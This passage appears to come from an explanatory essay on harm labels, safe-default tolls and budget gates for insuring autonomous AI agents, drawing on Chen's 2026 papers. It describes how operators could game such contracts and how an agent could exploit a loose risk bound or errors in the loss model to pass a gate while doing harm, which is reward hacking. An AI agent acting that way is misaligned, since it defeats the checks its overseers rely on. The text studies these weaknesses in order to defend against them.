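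Adding more varied models reduces this risk but increases false blame. If one of them always predicts that the vase would have survived, the highest label is 1 whenever a vase breaks, so the label depends only on the actual run. Each extra model also requires another full set of baseline simulations.

A designer can instead limit how far the agent's behaviour moves from the logs. If the robot may use the second corridor in at most 4 percent of runs, twice the logged share, the label stays at least 96.4 percent accurate. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking in practice requires limiting either the set of policies or the optimization. Keeping the agent close to the logs also prevents it from moving far towards better behaviour.

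### A default fixed by contract

An insurance proposal from May 2026 takes the choice of baseline away from whoever benefits from it. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes charging a toll for each action with outside effects, such as a payment, an email or a change to a database:

toll = max(0, risk if the agent acts − risk under the safe default)

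Both risks come from a simulation or a statistical estimate and give large losses extra weight. In the terms used here, the toll is interventional because it compares two predictions made before the action, although Chen calls it counterfactual.

The contract lists the safe default for each action in advance, so the company operating the agent can't choose a riskier default afterwards to lower the toll. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for paying an invoice is preparing the payment for approval. Suppose paying a suspicious invoice carries a risk of $100 and preparing the payment carries none, so the toll is $100. If the company could name another way of paying as the default, with a risk of $90, the toll would drop to $10.

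To deal with split actions, Chen prices the running total. Let E be the total exposure so far, for example the dollars refunded this month, and let Φ(E) be the total toll due on it. An action that adds ΔE costs

Φ(E + ΔE) − Φ(E)

When these charges are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total is the final Φ minus the initial Φ. Suppose Φ(E) = E²/10,000. A single refund of $1,000 costs $100. Ten refunds of $100, charged on the running total, cost $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, which also comes to $100. They would cost only $1 each if each started from zero.

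This no-splitting theorem applies within what Chen calls an underwriting boundary, such as one company's refunds in one currency over one month. It assumes that the insurer sees every action before pricing the next, and that the agent's actions within the boundary affect the risk only through their running total. The second assumption fails when order matters. For example, disabling a database's backup and then deleting the database is worse than doing the two in reverse order, even if the total exposure is the same. The theorem also holds for any Φ, including one that sets prices far too low, so it doesn't ensure that prices are accurate.

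An operator can still avoid part of the charge by opening a second account. Two accounts with $500 of refunds each would cost $25 apiece, or $50 together, which is half the proper total. Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, prevents this by adding up the exposure of all accounts under common control, which requires the insurer to find out who controls them.

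The same paper identifies a less obvious loophole, which involves invalid commands. In a test with refunds, the language model Kimi-K2.5 produced them about 36 percent of the time. An invalid command never reaches the pricing step, so a naive contract would record it as a safe action with no toll. An unreliable model would then look safer than a reliable one. Chen proposes sending such failures to a person and charging a fee at least as large as the average toll avoided. A harm label has the same weakness if a program records "false" whenever it can't compute the label.

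The last part of the proposal is a gate that decides whether each action may go ahead. The agent starts with a budget, and before each action the gate computes an upper bound on the toll. If the bound fits within the remaining budget, the gate allows the action and subtracts the bound. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the default or refers the decision to a person. With a budget of 100 and three actions whose bounds are 40, 35 and 30, the gate allows the first two and stops the third, because only 25 is left. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) tests the scheme on several kinds of task and finds that the gate refuses actions when reserves are low and allows more as reserves grow.

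If all the bounds hold with 95 percent probability, then with at least that probability the true tolls of the allowed actions add up to no more than the budget. This guarantee depends on the bounds, and an agent that chooses actions based on them can make them unreliable. In the two-corridor example, a bound of 0.1 for the second corridor is wrong in only 2 percent of the logged runs, so it could easily pass a check on the logs. With a budget of 1, the gate would then allow ten trips through that corridor, which do ten units of harm in total. Chen acknowledges that standard ways of calibrating such bounds generally fail when the agent's choices depend on the bounds, and that other methods are needed.

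Chen's second paper lists five ways an operator might game the contract: splitting actions, choosing the default late, using several accounts, producing invalid commands, and insuring one model while running another. The list does not include an agent finding an error in the loss model, and Chen states that resistance to gaming is not the same as safety. Chen also does not claim that tolls make agents safer overall, since an agent might shift harm elsewhere or stop acting.

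The contractual default helps against model error when its outcome is easy to predict. Saving a draft leads to almost no loss, so if a loss follows a sent email, nearly all of it counts towards the toll, and the insurer can compare its prices with the losses that actually occur. This comparison isn't possible when the default is for the robot to stand still, because once the vase is broken, nobody can observe whether it would have fallen if the robot had stood still.
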